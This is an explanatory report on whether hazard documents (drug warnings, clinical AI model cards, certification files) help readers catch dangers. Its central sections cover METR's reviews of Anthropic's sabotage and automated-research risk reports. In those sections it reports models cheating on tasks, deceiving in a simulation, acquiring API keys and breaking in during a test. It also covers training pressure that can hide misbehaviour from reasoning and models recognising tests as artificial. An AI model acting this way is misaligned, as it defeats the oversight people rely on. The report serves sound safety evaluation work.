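Earlier research fits this explanation. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs for cancer patients, summarises that research as showing that public health advisories often reduced the use of a drug but increased monitoring only briefly, and that they affected new users more than existing ones. Doctors seem to find it easier not to start patients on a drug than to keep using it with more care, though the evidence comes from a limited number of drugs.

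Many of the limitations in a system card call for repeated checks, which are more difficult than a single decision. If a chatbot gives unreliable medicine doses in one language, a hospital using it has to make sure staff check those answers every day. A developer could make the warning easier to follow by turning off dosing advice in that language by default. The hospital would then decide once whether to turn it on, and could read the warning then.

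### Warnings that may have harmed patients

A warning can also make doctors too cautious. In 2003 the FDA first warned that antidepressants may be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. It added a boxed warning for patients under 18 in 2005 and extended it to young adults in 2007. The FDA wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely.

*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings (2024)*, a systematic review, identified 34 studies of what followed and relied on the 11 that met its criteria for reducing bias. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings. Suicide deaths also rose markedly, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers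 used as a proxy for suicide attempts.

The order of events is consistent with the warnings having caused deaths but does not prove it, because many other things affect suicide rates. The evidence that care declined is stronger than the evidence about deaths. The review recommends that the FDA reassess the risks and benefits of the warnings.

The stop-smoking drug varenicline raises a similar concern. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports that use of the drug in Medicaid fell by 38% after the FDA warned of psychiatric side effects, and suggests that a decline in prescribing may have harmed public health. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016 after a large trial found no significant increase in those effects. Even for montelukast, studies disagree about whether the drug causes the effects described in its boxed warning.

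A fall in prescribing therefore suggests that doctors responded to a warning, but it does not show that patients became safer. The formula for catching hazards has the same weakness, because it counts any action that removes a hazard as a full success. A hospital might stop using an AI tool after reading about its false alarms, even though the tool had been finding patients whom busy staff would have missed. To judge that decision, the hospital would need to know how well its staff do without the tool, and the developer's documents are unlikely to cover that.

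### Clinicians as readers of AI documents

Since January 2025, American doctors have also had access to a kind of label for AI. Developers of federally certified health-record software have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The attributes include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its training data, its known risks and how well it performed in testing. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the closest the United States had come to requiring model cards for clinical AI, and reports that certified records support more than 96% of the country's hospitals.

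The requirement will end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed its removal in December 2025. A letter of objection from the California Department of Justice (2026) sets out ONC's reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had found no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened a source attribute.
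- No published research showed that the attributes had improved how health care organisations evaluate and use AI.
- Technology companies outside the certification programme did not have to meet the same requirement.
- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). The government estimates that the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, will save $1.55 billion. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination rules.

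ONC's evidence about readership is weak. The lack of public evidence that anyone opened the attributes doesn't show that nobody did, and counting readers would require access logs like the ones the SEC keeps for company filings. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. Still, it is plausible that few clinicians open a model card while treating a patient, and even Nonalgorithmic, which regrets the change, agrees with ONC about this.

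The main objection is that ONC considered the wrong readers. A large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed removal, and some commenters said the real audience was the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety. The Regulatory Review makes the same argument. If a purchasing committee reads a model card once and rejects a bad tool, it protects all of the hospital's patients even if no doctor ever opens the card, a benefit that counting bedside readers would miss.

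But there is also little evidence that committees used the cards. California cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but people can value transparency without reading the cards. California's own inquiry, which began in 2022, found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how the tools worked. This shows that hospitals lacked information, but not how many would use it if they had it.

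California's letter also includes a case in which a committee might have benefited from a good model card. A 2019 study in *Science* examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using health care costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. If a model card had disclosed that the tool relied on costs, a committee could have asked whether costs were a fair measure of need. But measuring how much this choice disadvantaged Black patients required comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health.

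California argues that if health care providers find model cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards. Research on drug warnings gives this some support, since warnings seem to work better when they specify an action. Many of the 31 attributes describe how a developer built and tested a tool, but not what a hospital should do with that information. ONC could have required fewer facts and clearer instructions, such as which patients a sepsis alert should not cover.

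ONC's argument that other regulators are responsible for safety is also incomplete, because the FDA does not review many of the tools in health records. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital may have neither the bargaining power to get the information nor the staff to assess it.

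## What expert reviewers find when they read an AI risk report

Most investors and doctors read in a hurry and cannot question the people who wrote the document, but a few reviewers of AI documents have had much better conditions. Between August 2025 and April 2026, a small team at the testing organisation METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. The team had weeks for each review, saw material that the public did not, and could question Anthropic's staff. If reviewers can find hazards in an opaque system by reading documents carefully, they ought to find them under these conditions.

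### How the reviews worked

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover sabotage, Anthropic's term for autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes much of the company's code could tamper with safety research or its successor's training data. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that a model could take over scientific research and speed it up beyond anyone's control.

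| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Risk | Sabotage | Sabotage | Automated research |
| Time from first material to final review | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Main non-public material | Full report, internal critique, sample test data, answers to a checklist | Full report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal critique, wording of a staff survey, signs of whether AI research was speeding up |
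| METR's view of the main conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but not because of the report's evidence |

For the March review, Anthropic shared its full report on 11 February, including five passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR discussed the report with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and sent back a draft review after two weeks. Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March, and METR updated its review the next day. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for withholding four of the passages and public safety for the fifth. METR thought that publishing them would have disadvantaged Anthropic somewhat and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. The passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

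Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the March and May reviews. METR accepted this during the trial of the process, but in future it wants Anthropic to be able only to remove confidential details. In March, METR reworded one minor objection that revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training. The veto is a weakness because the public would not see a review that Anthropic had blocked. But METR was free to say that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed a missing review, and the May review is critical enough to suggest that Anthropic tolerated criticism.

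METR graded each of Anthropic's main claims on whether the company had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It called an objection "significant" if it made a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the main conclusion, and "critical" if it was severe enough to affect that conclusion. METR raised no critical objections in any of the three reviews.

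### Comparing one document with another

Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of Anthropic's researchers. Most of its tests of the model's independent work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a staff survey. Anthropic wrote in the sabotage report that none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

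METR compared this sentence with Anthropic's fuller account in the system card for Opus 4.6. Three of the 16 had first said that such a replacement was likely, and two had said that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

Anthropic explained that some of the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, while others had become more pessimistic on reflection. This is plausible, since the question was complicated. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question and answered "unlikely". METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation, although it later saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

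METR also made a mistake when it wrote in its March review that all five respondents had changed their answers to "no". While METR was preparing the May review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the original response "was clearly answering something different".

| Account of the survey | Likely or already possible | Unlikely | No direct answer |
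|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic's summary | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Corrected count after METR's questions | 0 | 15 | 1 |

Any careful reader could have found the five changed answers, because the system card was public. But Anthropic's public documents did not reveal the missing answer, so METR learned of it only by asking how the company had run the survey.

METR classed the "0 of 16" wording as a minor issue because correcting it would probably not change the main conclusion. It classed the missing answer as a significant issue. It then removed that objection in an updated version of the May review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR (2026) advises readers to use the original version.

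### Testing the argument

METR's more serious objections were to the inferences Anthropic drew. In one example from October 2025, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was not reliable enough to carry out complicated plans, citing as part of its evidence that attackers could trick the model with hidden instructions. METR replied that being easy to trick is very weak evidence of how well a model handles complex tasks.

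The March review contains two larger objections. One concerns Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and investigations it used to look for harmful goals in Opus 4.6. Many of the tests used invented scenarios, which METR expected the model to be able to recognise as artificial. Anthropic had not studied in enough depth how often the model did so or how this affected its behaviour. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the assessment. It at least mostly agreed with every other claim it graded there. Anthropic had also used the assessment to argue that three of eight possible routes to sabotage carried little risk, and METR considered those arguments weaker as a result.

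The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR wanted the company to predict which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail at, so that a test could prove the prediction wrong. The staff survey, whose wording METR had seen by May, was a poor substitute. The lowest estimate participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which was too broad to show that the risk was very low. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

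The wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey began by telling participants that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these minor problems, along with the small number of participants. The sample size matters because even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given a genuine "no", up to 17% of all staff might still have said "yes" (using the formula for clean tests, (1 − p)^16 = 0.05).

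METR also found a gap between Anthropic's evidence and its conclusion. The survey was about whether the model could replace a researcher, and Anthropic used it to argue that the model could not fully automate AI research. Even if that is true, AI could still speed up research dangerously, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, assuming that models would automate it first. METR thought this was probably right but noted that the company had not argued for it.

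Anthropic took many of the objections seriously. An earlier draft of the October review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. In its February 2026 draft, Anthropic looked for the origins of harmful goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. METR objected that such goals could also arise at other stages. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped this objection, another significant one and six minor ones, and it changed its view of the claim in question from "mostly agree" to "agree".

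Fewer objections show that a report has improved, not that the model has become safer. Anthropic had revised only its case for Opus 4.6, not the model, which was already in public use. METR (2026) recommends its review of the February draft over its later review, which is sensible for anyone who wants to know how well Anthropic assessed the risk before it had outside help.

### What private answers revealed

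METR asked its most valuable question during the first review. It had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, some of them about whether training had rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave misbehaviour out of its reasoning, as the accidental penalty did in the small training run that Google reported in October 2026. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on Opus 4 had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

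Here METR helped Anthropic learn something about its own model, which a customer reading a published document cannot do. METR had not found the error in the text, but its question led someone at Anthropic to investigate. The result depended on that person looking in the right place and reporting honestly.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen what the company had told METR, so that any contradiction would stand out. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is reassuring but weak evidence. METR could not directly verify other information, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it used to train Opus 4 than earlier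 models.

During the March review, Anthropic settled several of METR's objections by answering them privately. METR had criticised Anthropic for not explaining why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models, but withdrew the criticism after learning the cause. Anthropic had also used software to scan its training exercises for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises and that people had done a basic check of those instead. METR then reduced its objection from significant to minor. The public cannot see all the information that changed METR's mind, so it has to trust METR's judgement in such cases.

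Other answers gave METR new reasons for doubt. Anthropic disclosed flaws in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The published score probably overstated the model's ability to do this. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes. Anthropic also gave METR more details about the model's tendency to acquire API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service. The cause of that tendency was unclear.

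### What METR learned by running the models

Some of METR's strongest evidence came from its own tests, which it had not run specifically for the review. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. These counts are not strictly comparable, because METR used different software for the two models and searched for cheating differently. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5, but METR does not consider that comparison rigorous either.

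METR also drew on work by other outsiders. For instance, Opus 4.6 behaved deceptively in a simulation where it ran a vending-machine business. It occasionally indicated that it thought it was in a game, which makes the deception less worrying.

These results helped METR judge how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. The assessment had failed to catch some low-severity misbehaviour, so METR reasoned that it might have missed other problems, including worse ones. METR could have argued from the report alone that artificial tests might miss things, but the results from outside the report let it point to behaviour that the tests had missed.

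### Agreeing with a conclusion that the report did not support

In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied solely on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Information that Anthropic had shared privately also helped, but METR did not consider it sufficient.

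A reader of METR's grades could easily miss how much its judgment relied on outside evidence. METR marked the conclusion "agree" and gave the reasoning a lower grade, but it listed no critical issues. METR calls an issue critical only if it is severe enough to put the conclusion itself in doubt, and the outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was right. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have classed some issues as critical. A developer can reach the right conclusion for poor reasons, so a regulator who wants to know whether a developer can assess its own risks should look at the grades for reasoning.

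Evidence from public use also arrives too late to help decide whether to release a model. METR said in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to advise on a much more capable model before its release will have no such record and depend more on the developer's report.

### Reading a system card from outside

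Most expert readers have no private contact with the developer. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, used only documents to analyse the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are two configurations of the same model, and Fable 5 has additional safeguards for general use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

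The researchers found several declines in safety. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. It was also worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. The researchers objected that Anthropic had reported these results quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They considered this the clearest sign that the company had presented the model more favourably than the evidence allowed.

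The sevenfold increase means little without the underlying rates. In one test of earlier models, UK AISI gave each model the beginning of an attempt to sabotage safety research and measured how often the model continued it. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time. None of the models in that round sabotaged research unprompted.

The card's executive summary partly supports the criticism. In it, Anthropic called Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests and slightly behind Mythos Preview, but did not mention the institute's result. Anthropic also described the model's resistance to attacks as broadly comparable to that of the same two predecessors, with scores on some tests falling between theirs. Readers have to work out for themselves that those scores are a decline from the better predecessor. The summary also highlighted a prompt-injection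 test on which Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far, so the evidence on that hazard was mixed.

The criticism is less fair on self-harm, because the summary acknowledged that the model's responses had become worse in some respects. It also said that Anthropic had largely dealt with the problem by changing the model's standing instructions on claude.ai, its chat service. Businesses that build their own products on the model write their own instructions, so they may not have the same protection, but a hurried reader could conclude that the problem was solved for everyone.

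The comparison with older cards also showed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. But the researchers found similar limits in the cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic still disclosed more than either company about contamination and how its models compared with others. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines in safety.

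One disclosure in the card did lead to a quick change. Anthropic had described a safeguard that reduced Fable 5's performance on certain advanced AI development work without telling the user. Readers objected publicly, and within two days of publishing the card, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to send such requests to an older model and notify users in its apps. This problem was unusually easy to find by reading the card, because Anthropic had deliberately designed the safeguard and described it, and readers could see why users would object without running a test.

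### Hazards missing from the file

In these reviews, expert readers found inconsistencies, overstated results and claims without enough support. They did not discover any specific hazard that was missing from the material they had, although Opus 4.6 had at least two such hazards.

On 7 April 2026, about a month after METR finished its March review, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of training episodes, the software that scores the model's work could see the model's written reasoning, so training may have influenced what the model wrote there. The error also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

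Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this had happened before. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) A question from METR had helped uncover the problem in Opus 4, and in the system card for Opus 4.6 Anthropic had disclosed another error of the same kind, which affected less than 0.01% of samples. A reader of that card still could not have known about the larger error.

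Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring software received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of the samples were faulty and the inspector knew what to look for, the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

The same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 0.01% of samples. A reviewer's question could have helped with the larger error if it had prompted Anthropic to carry out such an inspection, but the report itself gave reviewers little information to work from. The error might not have changed METR's overall verdict because, according to Redwood Research, Anthropic did not rely much on the model's written reasoning to argue that the risk was low.

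The second hazard, which led to the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, was more serious. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August, so METR could not have read about it in the report. METR reasonably suspected that the alignment assessment had missed some misbehaviour, and that suspicion now looks well founded. But METR could not tell from the report what the assessment had missed, and Anthropic could not have fixed the open internet connection based on such a general suspicion.

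Reviewers can also miss a hazard by not examining the relevant part of a report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safety filters and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". METR's May review covered only automated research and left out the February report's sections on those weapons, partly because METR lacked the relevant expertise. METR stated this limit plainly, but a customer who hears that outside experts reviewed a risk report may assume they reviewed all of it.

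### Very few cases

These reviews are a poor basis for estimating how often expert readers catch hazards. All three of METR's reviews concern one company, which invited the scrutiny and answered difficult questions. A company with more to hide might refuse to take part or choose a more lenient reviewer. METR also judged the risk low each time, so the reviews do not show how the process would work if the danger were large and admitting it would delay a valuable product.

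Even if all three conclusions turn out to be right, the formula for clean tests gives (1 − p)^3 = 0.05, so the record would be compatible with a reviewer who is wrong up to 63% of the time. The three reviews provide even less information than three independent tests would, because they share a reviewer and a developer, and two of them concern the same model.

More cases would help, but outside review of these reports is still optional. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. METR has begun to assess risks at several companies with more direct access to their systems, so its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) depends less on what developers choose to write.

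## Certification files that caught or missed a hazard

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports but had no power to stop a release. Officials who certify drugs, aircraft and cars have that power, and they also rely heavily on the maker's documents. After a disaster, investigators can often obtain the certification file, the maker's internal records and testimony from the file's reviewers, so they can work out where detection failed.

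Thalidomide, the RAF Nimrod, the Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars are unusually well documented because disasters lead to inquiries. When a reviewer keeps a dangerous product off the market, there is little to investigate. Even the successful American review of thalidomide is famous mainly because the drug injured thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. These cases are not a random sample, so they help explain how reviews fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

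### A sleeping pill with too little evidence

Thalidomide was a German sedative that many women took for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. In September 1960, the American company Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She recalled in an FDA oral history that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy start.

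Merrell's file was four volumes, each about the size of a city phone book, and covered the drug's chemistry, animal tests and use in patients. Approval was automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days. A reviewer could prevent this by declaring the application incomplete and giving specific reasons, and the 60 days started again when the company resubmitted it.

All three of the FDA's reviewers found problems. The chemist, who could read German, noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might explain why large doses had not hurt them. Kelsey thought that most of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies and did not support Merrell's claims. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's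 *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

None of this revealed a specific danger. Kelsey first learned of one from outside the file, when she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* in early 1961. In it, Dr. Leslie Florence reported painful tingling in the hands and feet of patients who had taken thalidomide long-term. Labels in Europe already warned of this nerve damage. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, said he had seen the letter at about the same time as Kelsey, but he did not mention it in their phone calls until she asked. In May 1961 she wrote to him that Merrell apparently had evidence of nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly.

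The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. FDA doctors had recently become concerned that a fetus cannot process drugs as an adult does, and a pregnant woman might take a sleeping pill for months. Merrell had studied only its use late in pregnancy. The company was unwilling to do a longer study but offered to add a label warning that the effects in pregnancy were unknown. Kelsey later said that her objections were theoretical and rested largely on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. She had not specifically foreseen missing limbs.

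Doctors in Europe discovered the real hazard by seeing its effects in children born there. On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. *Thalidomide-Revisited* puts the number of affected children worldwide at over 10,000.

Murray argued that if thalidomide caused problems in pregnancy, someone would have noticed, because so many people used it. METR relied partly on a similar argument when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate dangerous research. The argument is stronger for Opus 4.6, because a model that automated a field of research would be hard to overlook. Thalidomide's harm was easier to miss because birth defects appeared months after the mother took the drug, at doses that did her no harm, and doctors took a long time to connect the defects to the drug.

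Kelsey's refusal also protected fewer people than the FDA had assumed. The agency believed that Merrell had supplied the drug to 30 or 40 doctors for trials. In 1962 it learned that more than 1,000 had received it, and that Merrell had told some of them not to bother much with records. The FDA linked ten cases of severe limb defects to these trial supplies. A rule that lets officials block the sale of an AI system would have a similar gap, because it would not cover how the developer uses the system before selling it. For example, the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 happened during a test.

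### A safety case with the fatal hazard left open

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a hot pipe in a compartment that had no fire suppression. British rules had required a safety case for military aircraft since 2002, and the Nimrod had one. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

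The defence company BAE Systems, which had inherited the aircraft from its original makers, did most of the work on the file. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap because a hazard could carry both labels, as did Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot pipe. The file therefore listed the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft, but the work on it was unfinished.

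At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017) wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. BAE Systems (2009) accepted responsibility for its failings and apologised.

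Reading the reports would not have been enough, though. The ministry team later went through the outstanding hazards itself and graded H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Baber, said the team had rated such an explosion "improbable", and that a higher rating would have led to further action. Haddon-Cave blames a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The team had a new reason to question that assumption in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base had also not been involved in preparing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

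Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended making them much shorter, giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them, and renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers rather than argue that a system was safe. He also criticised auditors who check whether a company followed the right process but not whether its argument is sound.

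Much of this applies to AI, where developers also write safety cases. A regulator could require the first page of every AI safety case to list the hazards the developer has not resolved, which would make it harder to sign off a file like the Nimrod's by accident. This would help less with recognizing hazards, which is more difficult in AI. Someone who inspected the Nimrod's compartment could see that fuel might reach a pipe at 400 degrees, an obvious danger, but nobody can inspect an AI model in the same way.

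### Software that outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward and higher. This made the aircraft tend to pitch its nose up too far in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

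The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the central flaw. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to keep pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

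Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. After test flights in 2016, it extended the software to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees. The finished version could repeatedly move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

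The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not kept the technical details of MCAS up to date during certification. FAA specialists could not have learned from Boeing's documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. According to Reuters, the panel also found that Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function in those documents.

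Boeing employees noted in 2013 that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training requirements. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA gave MCAS little emphasis because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it omit MCAS from the pilots' manual, arguing that the system operated far outside normal flight.

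Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says it repeatedly told regulators about the system and described it as new. This is compatible with the panel's finding that FAA staff knew about MCAS, but that separate groups received fragments of the information, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. The panel thinks the specialists would probably have demanded a formal paper on this unusual use of the stabiliser if they had known the details. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

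The safety assessment also depended on how fast pilots would react. Federal guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about an assessment in which a reaction slower than 10 seconds was catastrophic, so the company had early evidence of this dependence. Leaving MCAS out of the manual made a quick response less likely, because pilots did not know what was pushing the nose down.

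The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but the international panel also criticised Boeing and the FAA. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who had authority to approve design changes on the agency's behalf.

AI documents can go out of date in the same way. After publishing a system card, a developer may give the model new tools or change its standing instructions without reassessing the old test results. Many AI safeguards also depend on human reactions. A developer may argue that a chatbot's wrong medicine doses are a small risk because a nurse will check them. That argument depends on how often busy nurses catch such errors when the chatbot is usually right, and a reviewer can ask for that evidence without understanding how the model works.

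### Cars that behaved well only in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 passed US emissions tests in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars detected when they were being tested and turned the emission controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, at up to 40 times the legal limit.

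The study that exposed this was meant to show European legislators that diesels could meet strict American limits. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, asked for a study of diesel cars sold in the United States, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University researchers who carried it out. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000, just over a third of the budget they had proposed.

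For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the team fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, generally met the limit, so the routes and equipment could not explain the Volkswagen results.

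The road measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen admitted the cause in September 2015, almost 16 months after the team submitted its report. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company did so only after regulators demanded an explanation.

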